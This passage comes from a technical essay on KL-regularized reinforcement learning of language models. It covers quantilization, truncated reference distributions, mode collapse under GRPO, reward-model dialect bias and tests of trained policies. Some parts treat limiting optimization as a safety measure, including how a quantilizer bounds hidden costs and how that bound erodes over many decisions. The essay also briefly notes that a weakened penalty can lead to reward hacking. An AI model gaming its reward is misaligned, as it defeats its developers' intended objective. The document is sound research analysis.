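Another objection is that quantilization is equivalent to maximization with limited output. "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", a 2021 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. In a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimizer can identify a suitable sample by its position on the list, using about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, a strategy that takes n bits to describe has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will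 do at least as well. The post concludes that quantilizers fail, because researchers had already judged limits on an AI's output to be inadequate.

The equivalence holds for the score but not for the hidden cost. An optimizer that selects one of 1,000 samples from a trusted model can raise the expected hidden cost at most a thousandfold. An optimizer that can write any ten bits has no such limit, because those bits might be an instruction that the trusted model would almost never give. The second half of the argument also needs a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and there is no reason to expect a model of human text to meet that requirement closely. The objection still gives a useful sense of scale, since ten bits of selection cannot turn a weak model into a brilliant one.

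### Many decisions

The cap applies to each choice separately. If a policy makes T choices, each with a multiplier of at most 1/q, a particular combination can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

Taylor illustrated the problem with a trading system that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. The base distribution chooses at random, so even full control over a decision only doubles the probability of either option. But suppose another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million choices, runs the record as a program. A system with a cap of 2 per decision could write any million-bit program, including one that the base distribution would practically never produce.

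If the costs of separate decisions add up, the danger disappears, and the total expected cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q. Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption. It treats the unknown cost as a penalty on the reward at each step and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. The method does not cover harms that arise only from a combination of steps.

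For a language model, the cap of 1/A applies to a complete response, however many tokens it contains, because the reward and the policy are both defined over whole responses. But the caps multiply when an agent receives a new prompt and a new threshold at every step of a long task. If A is 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of acceptable responses can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. A single threshold for the finished task would give a cap of one over the probability that the reference policy completes it acceptably. That cap might be lower or higher than the product of the per-step caps, depending on how many ways there are to succeed.

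### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers methods that limit optimization, a family that includes quantilization. It notes that researchers have not tested most of these methods in frontier systems. The exception is myopic training with approval feedback, in which an overseer rewards each step for looking sensible rather than for its later results. The paper calls for more experiments to show how the methods trade safety against performance and whether developers can make them competitive.

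The performance lost by using a threshold depends on the task. When a verifier marks answers right or wrong, the truncated reference distribution always gives a right answer, so a maximizer can't get a higher reward. But a developer who wants the fastest possible program or the strongest possible chess move has a reason to keep raising the threshold, and each increase brings the policy closer to a maximizer.

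## How much diversity the truncated distribution contains

With a step reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among acceptable responses, but those responses may not be varied. If the reference policy gives the same answer almost every time it succeeds, so does the optimal policy. A perfectly trained model can then look as if it has mode-collapsed.

### Three acceptable answers

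Suppose a prompt has three acceptable kinds of answer, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.001. The acceptance rate A is their sum, 0.321. Each kind may include many wordings, but the optimum multiplies the probability of every acceptable wording by the same factor, so both the wordings and the kinds keep their relative proportions.

| Kind of answer | Reference policy | Truncated distribution | Chance of appearing in ten truncated samples |
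|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.300 | 93.5% | almost 100% |
| Less common | 0.020 | 6.2% | 47% |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.3% | 3% |

The effective number of kinds is about 1.3. A user would need about 220 samples for a 50% chance of seeing the rare kind. Pass@k is 1 here for every k, so it would not reveal the low diversity.

Ten samples from the reference policy include the rare kind only 1% of the time. Truncation makes the rare kind about three times as likely, but it does the same for the common kind, which is still 300 times as probable. No value of β changes that ratio, so a developer who wants a more even mix needs a different target distribution, such as those some later training methods use.

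### Total entropy can rise or fall

The entropy of the reference policy has three parts:

H(π_ref) = h(A) + A·H(π_trunc) + (1 − A)·H(π_rej).

The first part, h(A) = −A log A − (1 − A) log(1 − A), is the uncertainty about whether a response will be acceptable. The other two are the entropies within the acceptable and unacceptable groups, in proportion to how often each group occurs. Truncation leaves only H(π_trunc), so the change in total entropy is

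H(π_trunc) − H(π_ref) = (1 − A)·[H(π_trunc) − H(π_rej)] − h(A).

Truncation lowers entropy if the wrong answers are at least as varied as the right ones. If the reference policy in the example always makes the same mistake when it fails, truncation lowers the effective number of answers from 2.0 to 1.3. If it spreads its failures evenly over 100 mistakes, the effective number falls from 46 to 1.3. The final distribution is the same in both cases.

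Truncation raises entropy when one wrong answer has most of the probability and many right answers share the rest. For example, if one wrong answer has probability 0.9 and ten right answers share the other 0.1 equally, truncation raises the effective number of answers from 1.7 to 10. A change in total diversity therefore does not show whether a model has lost any acceptable answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates the two effects in Olmo 3, a family of open models with released checkpoints from each stage of training. The study measured how far apart responses were in meaning, both for all outputs and for correct outputs only. Between the base model and the final models, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two programming tests, it accounted for 38% and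 less than 10%. If the final models had been exact truncations of the base model, these figures would all have been zero.

The base model's correct answers were not very varied either. The effective number of distinct answers, counting similar ones as partly the same, was about 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the final models on most tasks. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes common responses more likely, so the base model's unmodified distribution is probably somewhat broader.

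### Choosing the reference policy

The reference model can be the pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, or a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, and the same threshold gives a different truncated distribution for each. The table extends the example with invented but plausible probabilities and gives the leakage at β = 0.2 with Δ = 1.

| Reference policy | Probabilities of the three kinds | A | Effective number after truncation | Leakage |
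|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.45 | 5.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuned | 0.30, 0.02, 0.001 | 0.32 | 1.29 | 1.4% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning | 0.90, 0.01, 0.00001 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.07% |

The pretrained model gives the most varied optimum, but it fails most often, so it needs a smaller β to reach the same reliability. The checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning is easy to make reliable, but its optimum almost always gives the common answer.

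According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reference is typically a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Between these two stages, some developers add direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The next table gives the share of the base model's diversity in meaning that remained in the Olmo checkpoints after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

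| Training line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning. Olmo's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so the final models are not estimates of a truncated distribution. But a penalty at that stage would normally have kept the model close to the DPO checkpoint, which had already lost more than 60% of the base model's diversity. Some of that lost diversity was among wrong answers, which truncation would have removed anyway.

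The training data affected how much diversity the model lost at each stage. Supervised fine-tuning for the Think line used reasoning written by only two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the resulting checkpoint and trained on a broader mix of sources, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. A developer may therefore be able to make a narrow reference policy more diverse before reward training begins.

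Going back to the base model lowers performance. Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In creative writing, a judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The effective number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, but a reader wouldn't notice that loss of diversity from a single story.

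### How similar different models are

Using several models could add variety if their reference policies differed. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted the responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos.

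Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these figures are less dramatic than they look. Responses to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. So the lowest averages between models are about what we would expect from responses with different ideas. Some excess similarity remains, because the original study's pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

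Counting ideas avoids this problem. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river, a larger share than among the 15 newer models described earlier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that a model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

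Rewording the prompt changes the reference distribution. Asking for unexpected imagery, or for something other than what most models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A narrow reference policy may therefore accurately reflect what people write. If so, truncation preserves that narrowness, and sampling from several models that are narrow in the same way adds little diversity.

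### Resetting the reference policy

During a long training run, developers sometimes replace the reference policy with the current model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training progresses, which shrinks the updates. The paper periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot, which lets the model keep improving.

At the exact optimum, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again, so after n rounds

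π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n·r(y)/β).

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula in terms of 1/β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent result that n rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a KL coefficient of β/n.

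If the acceptable responses earn equal rewards, resetting reduces leakage without changing the ratios between those responses. In the three-answer example with Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, 98.6% of responses are acceptable after one round and 99.99% after two, while the common kind stays at 93.5% of the acceptable responses.

Graded rewards behave differently, because every round applies the same preference again. The table shows shares of the acceptable responses at β = 0.2 when one kind earns 0.05 more than the other two.

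| Rounds | Common kind, equal rewards | Common kind, if it earns 0.05 more | Rare kind, if it earns 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 99.4% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 93.5% | over 99.99% | 98.6% |

When the rare kind has the advantage, the mix at first becomes slightly more even. Over enough rounds, though, the favoured kind takes over, whether it started out rare or common. A reward flat enough to preserve the mix for one round may therefore fail to preserve it over forty.

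If the developer also changes the test between rounds, the policy approaches the original reference conditioned on passing every test, provided that some responses pass them all. These responses still have their original proportions.

Resetting the reference also makes training errors harder to undo. While the reference stays fixed, if training has made an acceptable answer too rare, the penalty pushes its probability back up. After a reset, the penalty is measured against the reduced probability. If imperfect training cuts the relative probability of the rare kind of answer tenfold in one round, the exact optimum of the next round preserves that reduction.

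Huang and colleagues prove that if each round of training comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts every policy along the way gives a top-scoring response at least half as often as the base model does. This sets a lower limit on the total probability of top-scoring responses, but doesn't constrain how that probability is divided among them, so a policy that always gave the same top-scoring response to a prompt would still meet the guarantee.

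Resetting the reference model is equivalent to weakening the penalty only at the optimum. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% of the time with a fixed reference model. No value of β closed the gap, which they attribute to how resets change the path of training. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, resets made almost no difference. Win rates do not measure whether the summaries became more or less varied.

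### When the scorer accepts too little

A varied reference policy does not help if the scorer rejects most of the variety. In the three-answer example, suppose the scorer wrongly rejects the less common kind. The limit then gives the common kind 99.7% of the time and never gives the rejected kind, even though the remaining two answers keep their correct proportions.

Even an automatic check can exclude some correct responses. Ackermann and colleagues describe rule-based rewards for mathematics that require the final answer in a particular format, so a correct answer in any other format loses reward. This usually does little harm. Learned scorers can reject responses for differences that matter more, for example when typicality bias pushes unusual responses below the threshold.

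*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language. On average, the models agreed with human preferences 4 percentage points less often when the texts were in African American Language. All 17 gave higher average scores to the mainstream version when the texts were machine-translated, but only six favoured it in pairs that people had written, so awkward translation may explain part of the preference. The models also tended to prefer mainstream replies when the prompt was in African American Language.

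In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found weaker and less consistent effects. Ten reward models scored identical answers to the same reasoning problems written in two dialects. Eight models had a statistically significant preference for one dialect, but the differences were small and the preferred dialect depended on the task. This is less direct evidence about which responses a scorer would accept, because only the dialect of the question changed.

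A threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in acceptance. Suppose scores are normally distributed and one dialect scores half a standard deviation lower on average. If 50% of responses in the higher-scoring dialect pass, 31% in the lower-scoring dialect do. With a stricter threshold, the pass rates might be 15% and 6%, and with a stricter one still, 1% and 0.24%. The ratio between the two rates grows from 1.6 to about 4.

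Viewpoints can drop out in the same way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven reward models gave to answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches included people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the reward models to adopt another group's preferences did not remove the bias. If the threshold falls between the scores of two answers to a contested question, the limiting distribution includes the higher-scoring answer and excludes the other.

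Averaging people's ratings has a similar effect even when the scorer predicts the average perfectly. Suppose 40% of readers rate a poem 5 out of 5 and the rest rate it 1. Its average is 2.6, so it fails a threshold of 3, while a bland poem that everyone rates 3 passes. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models track human ratings less closely on responses that divide annotators, so errors in real scorers can add to this problem.

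### Testing a trained model

The derivation also gives a test of whether training has preserved the reference proportions. At the optimum, every acceptable response satisfies

log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) = log(1 − L) − log A.

The right-hand side is the same for all acceptable responses to a prompt, and close to −log A when the leakage L is small. To run the test, a developer samples responses from the reference policy, keeps the acceptable ones, and computes log π(y) − log π_ref(y) for each, where π is the trained policy. The share of acceptable samples estimates A.

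Suppose training in the three-answer example has produced the policy below, where each kind of answer counts as a single response. Since A is 0.321, −log A is 1.14.

| Kind of answer | Reference policy | Trained policy | log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.300 | 0.985 | 1.19 |
| Less common | 0.020 | 0.005 | −1.39 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 |

The log-ratios are far from constant, so the policy has lost relative diversity. Their average over acceptable reference samples measures how much, because

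average log-ratio = −log A − KL(π_trunc‖π).

The forward KL is the amount by which the average log-ratio falls short of −log A. Here the average is 1.00, so the forward KL is about 0.13. Leakage of 1% accounts for only 0.01 of this, and the rest comes from the changed mix of acceptable answers. The average can hide the loss of a rare kind of answer, so the lowest individual log-ratios are also worth checking. In this case the rare kind has almost disappeared, but it contributes only 0.025 to the total.

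The samples must come from the reference policy. Among the trained policy's acceptable responses, 99.5% are of the common kind, with a log-ratio of 1.19. They would seem to pass the test, since 1.19 is close to 1.14 and hardly varies. A thousand samples from the trained policy have only a 0.1% chance of including the rare kind, compared with 63% for a thousand from the reference policy. Training has the same problem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, what the algorithm can learn from depends on what the current policy still produces.

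The test can fail because the rewards were unequal or because training ended away from the optimum. At β = 0.001, the common kind would gain this much on the rare kind at the exact optimum if its reward were only 0.008 higher. The developer can check the recorded rewards, and if they were equal, the second cause explains the loss.

Small changes in token probabilities accumulate, so the log-ratios of long responses vary even when the mix of ideas has not changed. With 500 tokens and independent changes of about 0.05 per token, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 1.1. To compare kinds of answer rather than wordings, the developer can average the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), not its logarithm, over the reference samples of each kind. At the optimum, this average is the same for every acceptable kind. Estimating it takes many samples because a few very large ratios can dominate the average.

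Sampling at a lower temperature or discarding improbable tokens changes the distribution and can remove the responses the test is meant to find. On hard prompts, few reference samples are acceptable, so the test requires many more of them. If the same scorer is used to filter the samples, the test cannot detect dialects or viewpoints that the scorer rejects. Detecting these requires people or a separate scorer to judge the rejected samples.

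## Why gradient training can end far from the optimum

At any positive β, the exact optimum gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The inference fails because a positive probability can be much too small for the response ever to appear, and because a trained network may be far from the optimum.

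Training can miss the optimum because the network cannot represent it, because gradient ascent does not reach it, or because the training code maximizes something other than J. In Dymetman's terms, the first is a misspecification gap and the second is an optimization gap.

### What the network has to represent

A language model chooses one token at a time, so it has to apply the truncation token by token. Write A(prefix) for the probability that the reference policy, having written a given prefix, goes on to finish with an acceptable response. The truncated reference distribution then gives the next token x the probability

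π_ref(x | prefix) · A(prefix + x) / A(prefix).

To match the truncated distribution, the network must compute at every step how much each possible token would change the chance of success. On a hard mathematics problem, that means predicting which half-finished arguments will work. Dymetman cites proofs that for some models and quite simple verifiers, no model of the same type can represent the truncated distribution. Repeating one acceptable response is much easier, because the network only has to learn one token for each position.

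### When the code maximizes something else

Some developers set β to zero, which removes the preference for the truncated distribution over other fully acceptable policies. *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent methods that drop the penalty or weaken it during training. It notes that these methods can improve pass@k, but that a weaker penalty often makes training unstable and can lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

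Even with a positive β, the code may compute the wrong gradient. GRPO estimates the divergence from each sampled response as u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(y)/π(y). The average over samples from the policy is the intended reverse KL. But if the code differentiates the expression while treating the samples as fixed, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have used the forward KL by accident. With equal rewards, this mistake changes the leakage at the exact optimum but not the ratios among acceptable responses. Samples from an older version of the model complicate the gradient further, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight them so that each form of the penalty gets its correct gradient.

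GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, often around 20%, the current batch cannot raise it further. A token with probability 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that clipping barely changes the average direction of training when the steps are small, so it matters mainly when they are large.

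Small groups of samples add noise. Suppose two right answers are equally likely and a group contains eight right responses. The chance of exactly four of each is 27%, so most such groups contain more of one answer than the other. These fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a small population.

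### The bigram experiment

Dymetman studied the misspecification gap in a model small enough that everything can be calculated exactly. A response is three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine sequences valid. In the reference policy, each token depends on all the earlier ones, with mildly uneven random probabilities, and about 35% of the sequences it generates are valid.

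The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It can't link the third token to the first, so it can't represent the truncated reference distribution. For each value of β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J, computing the gradient from all 27 sequences to avoid sampling noise.

| β | Entropy of trained policy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
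| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β fell, validity approached 1, but the policy's entropy dropped to about 0.04. The truncated distribution has an entropy of about 2.0, equivalent to about seven equally likely sequences. The policy's total variation distance from the truncated distribution fell as the policy stopped producing invalid sequences, then rose and settled near 0.67. A separate search found a bigram policy at a distance of about 0.37. Eight repetitions with different random reference policies showed the same pattern. At β = 0.02, validity averaged 0.996 and the distance averaged 0.70.

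Bigram policies that come closer to the truncated distribution make more errors. For instance, the one with the smallest forward KL from that distribution gives a valid sequence only 39% of the time. At small β, it therefore has a much lower J than a policy that always answers 000, and most developers would probably also consider it worse.

The bigram restriction explains only part of the loss. A bigram policy can produce three different sequences and still be fully valid, for example by picking the first token at random and copying it twice. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together have about 51% of the truncated distribution's probability, so a policy that kept these three in their reference proportions would be at a distance of about 0.49. It would also be closer to the reference policy than one that always produces 000, so it has a higher J at every positive β. Gradient ascent did not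 find this policy, so the drop from three sequences to one is an optimization gap.

Dymetman saw an optimization gap more directly after lifting the restriction and letting the third token depend on both earlier tokens, so that the policy class contained the exact optimum. Training at small β from the reference policy still collapsed, because the steep early gain in validity pushed the policy towards a single sequence before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. This suggests lowering β in stages, although Dymetman did not pursue the idea further.

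### Trading coverage for accuracy

When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of coverage. If a prompt has two equally likely right answers and the reward gap is 1, dropping one of them lowers the objective by β log 2. At β = 0.001 this is about 0.0007, so a gain in accuracy of 0.07 percentage points offsets it. A gain of only 0.7 percentage points offsets dropping 999 of 1,000 equally likely right answers.

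A policy that could adjust every probability separately would never face this trade-off, because it could remove its errors and keep both answers. A network, however, uses the same parameters for all its responses. For example, a network that can produce two proofs of a theorem may sometimes begin one and finish with a step from the other. It can avoid this mistake by no longer producing one of the proofs.

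When β is zero, the objective has no penalty for losing an answer and no term that restores it. Suppose there are two right answers and sampling noise has reduced the second one's probability to 0.001. A group of eight samples then includes it less than 1% of the time. When a group contains the first answer and a mistake but not the second answer, the update reinforces only the first.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a simulation of GRPO with three correct tokens. Even when all three started equally likely, uneven samples broke the tie and one token came to dominate. More uneven starting probabilities made the collapse faster and more predictable. The total probability of a correct token stayed high throughout, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. Once a token became too rare to be sampled, it could not recover.

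With a positive β, the KL penalty favours restoring a lost answer. But algorithms usually estimate the penalty from the same samples as the reward, so when one answer has nearly all the probability, the penalty has little effect on a rare answer until that answer is sampled.

### How a small lead grows

Sampling noise can start a collapse, but ordinary gradient ascent would widen an existing lead even with perfect gradients. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a softmax policy with one adjustable score per answer and no penalty. The advantage aᵢ of answer i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the answer's score is pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's current probability. The log-ratio of two answers' probabilities therefore changes at the rate

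pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, every right answer's advantage equals the error rate, and this reduces to the formula given earlier for a softmax policy. The more common right answer extends its lead because the policy samples it, and therefore reinforces it, more often.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with an agent moving on a grid. Two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. If all the paths were equally likely at the start, the truncated starting policy would choose the first destination 83% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training but ended up choosing the first almost 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus.

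They conclude that ratios between answers grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or algorithm. This is too strong for right-or-wrong rewards, because the advantage that makes the ratios grow disappears as errors disappear.

Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO let us calculate how far the collapse goes. The researchers group responses by approach and separate the mix of right answers from the overall error rate. Let yᵢ be answer i's share of the right answers and zₖ answer k's share of the wrong ones. Then log(yᵢ/yⱼ) grows at a rate proportional to yᵢ − yⱼ, and the log-odds of answering correctly grow at a rate proportional to Σyᵢ² + Σzₖ². Both rates have the same constant of proportionality, which cancels when we divide one by the other, so the mix at a given error rate does not depend on the speed of training.

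The table applies this to a case with no KL penalty. One wrong answer starts with a probability of one half, and two right answers split the other half 60% to 40%.

| Error rate | More common right answer | Less common right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

The exact optimum for any positive β would keep the shares at 60% and 40% in every row. If the errors are spread evenly over many wrong answers, the collapse is faster. The more common right answer then has about 99% of the total by the time the error rate reaches 1%.

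Sinha et al. and Rad et al. agree that, without a penalty, the right answer that was most common at the start eventually gets all the probability. But under plain gradient ascent, its lead eventually grows at most linearly with training time, which is much slower than exponential growth, so a run that stops early may keep a fair amount of diversity.

The two papers conflict over whether the algorithm matters. Rad and colleagues consider an update that maximizes the average advantage minus a KL penalty measured from the current policy. It multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of the answer's advantage. Answers with equal advantages get equal multipliers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. In the limit of small steps, this is the natural policy gradient described earlier, which reaches the truncated distribution even without a penalty for moving away from the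 reference policy. Collapse therefore results from how ordinary gradient ascent maximizes the objective, and this update avoids it, at least when every answer has its own adjustable score.

Sinha and colleagues describe KL regularization as merely opposing the collapse. Adding the standard penalty to their equation shows when it succeeds. For right answers, the advantage aᵢ becomes

e + β(K − log(pᵢ/π_ref(i))),

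where e is the error rate and K is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. While e is much larger than β, the equation is almost the same as without a penalty, and the common answer pulls ahead. The penalty takes over only when the error rate has fallen to roughly the size of β. At β = 0.001, an initial split of 60 to 40 has by then become about 93 to 7. If every answer keeps some probability, the only policy at which the forces balance is the exact optimum, so with exact gradients the lost answer would eventually recover. But the restoring force is proportional to β, and training may well stop first. A larger β takes over earlier, while the mix is still close to that of the reference policy, which may be why Dymetman's warm starts helped.

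The evidence from language models is less direct. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with β = 0 and groups of eight. With an accurate verifier, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from about 13% to 21%. They did not measure the variety of correct programs, so this experiment does not test their prediction that one approach wins, which comes from the equations.

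Sinha and colleagues measured coverage by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known, with equal rewards for valid answers and a KL penalty. After GRPO, the model's samples recovered 16% of the valid answers on causal puzzles, 32% on three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% on Boolean logic. When they gave a higher reward to answers that were rare within a group, the same model recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. The network can evidently represent a much more varied policy than GRPO found. However, they do not report recovery rates before training, and the modified reward aims for an even mix of answers. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a narrow reference policy, whose proportions the exact optimum would have kept.

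### When accuracy falls too

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) use "collapse" differently, to mean a sudden drop in accuracy late in training. They group a prompt's responses into "strategies", sets of responses whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together when the model's parameters change. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods.

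Their first theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, and that the learning rate and response length fall within certain ranges. One strategy then very probably ends up with nearly all the probability on a given prompt. Another theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy over a whole test set. They conclude that training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer maintain its accuracy. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty.

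Accuracy stayed high as diversity vanished in the bigram experiment and the three-token simulation because each had only one task, which a single memorized response solves perfectly. But a model that has to solve many different problems, some of them new, may need methods that training on other prompts has suppressed.

Huang, Xu and Li also prove that, even with a KL penalty, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β. This is consistent with the result for equal rewards, where the difference is zero. But strategies can have unequal rewards even when every right answer earns the same, because some strategies fail more often.

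Suppose the reference policy uses algebra and geometry equally often on a problem, and algebra works 90% of the time and geometry 80%. If training can change only how often the model uses each strategy, their effective rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and at β = 0.01 the optimum favours algebra by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If training can also remove the failed attempts within each strategy, the model can reach the truncated distribution, which uses algebra 53% of the time and geometry 47%. A network that cannot predict which attempts will fail is closer to the first case. A misspecification gap can therefore make the strategies' rewards unequal even though every right answer earns the same reward, and a small β magnifies the difference.

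### The "1 or 2" experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues' task with the integers 1 and 2, described earlier, comes close to a direct test of the theory in a language model. Qwen2.5-3B could earn the reward only if it wrote its reasoning and its answer between specified tags. The runs used β from 0.001 to 0.1, with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty.

Most runs earned nearly the full reward within about 500 training steps. All but one of the ordinary runs in the main comparison ended with a single digit. The paper's appendix shows how the numbers of 1s and 2s changed during training in the ordinary runs that reached a high reward, for both kinds of penalty.

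The reference policy gives 1 more often than 2. The exact optimum would keep the same ratio under either penalty, but GX-Chen and colleagues do not state what it is. If the ratio was 3 to 1, the optimal policy would answer 2 a quarter of the time, and if it was 9 to 1, a tenth of the time. For the optimum to produce fewer than one 2 in every 500 valid answers, the ratio would have to be more extreme than 499 to 1.

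The choice of β should hardly matter either. If the reference model follows the format half the time, the reverse-KL optimum at β = 0.1 already leaves only about 0.005% of responses invalid, so all the tested values of β have practically the same optimum. A reference model that strongly favors 1s could explain the runs that ended with only 1s, but not those that ended with only 2s.

In the abstract of the paper's conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute concentrated outputs to the objective, arguing that a weak penalty and equal rewards tend to specify a concentrated target. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so a target that keeps a 15 to 1 ratio between two right answers can count as collapsed. This is a fair criticism of the target for anyone who wants an even mix, but it does not explain why a policy would lose an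 answer that the target keeps.

In parallel runs, they changed the rewards so that the exact optimum gives all acceptable responses the same probability. They call this mode anchoring. It picks the acceptable response z in the batch that has the highest reference probability, and gives every acceptable response y the reward

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.001, it adds only 0.0022 to the reward of a response nine times rarer than z under the reference policy. Yet many of the mode-anchored runs learned the format and gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Under both penalties, they matched the ordinary runs in reward and gave more varied answers.

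With a reverse-KL penalty, the ordinary and mode-anchored objectives penalize a response's current log-probability with the same weight, β, but they differ in the mix of answers at which the penalty balances. Under mode anchoring, that mix is an even split, where pᵢ − pⱼ is zero and neither answer has a lead that can grow. Under the ordinary objective, it is the reference ratio, where the digit 1 is already ahead and gains further with every mistake the model makes. This may be why the small adjustment helped so much. The mode-anchored runs also rule out a misspecification gap as the cause of the collapse on this task, since the same network could represent a nearly even mix and gradient training could reach it.

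## Training methods that aim at the truncated distribution or a more even one

The optimum of ordinary KL-regularized training approaches the truncated reference distribution as β falls, but gradient training often ends far from it. Some methods train toward that distribution more directly. Others train toward a more even distribution, in which rare acceptable responses are nearly or exactly as likely as common ones.

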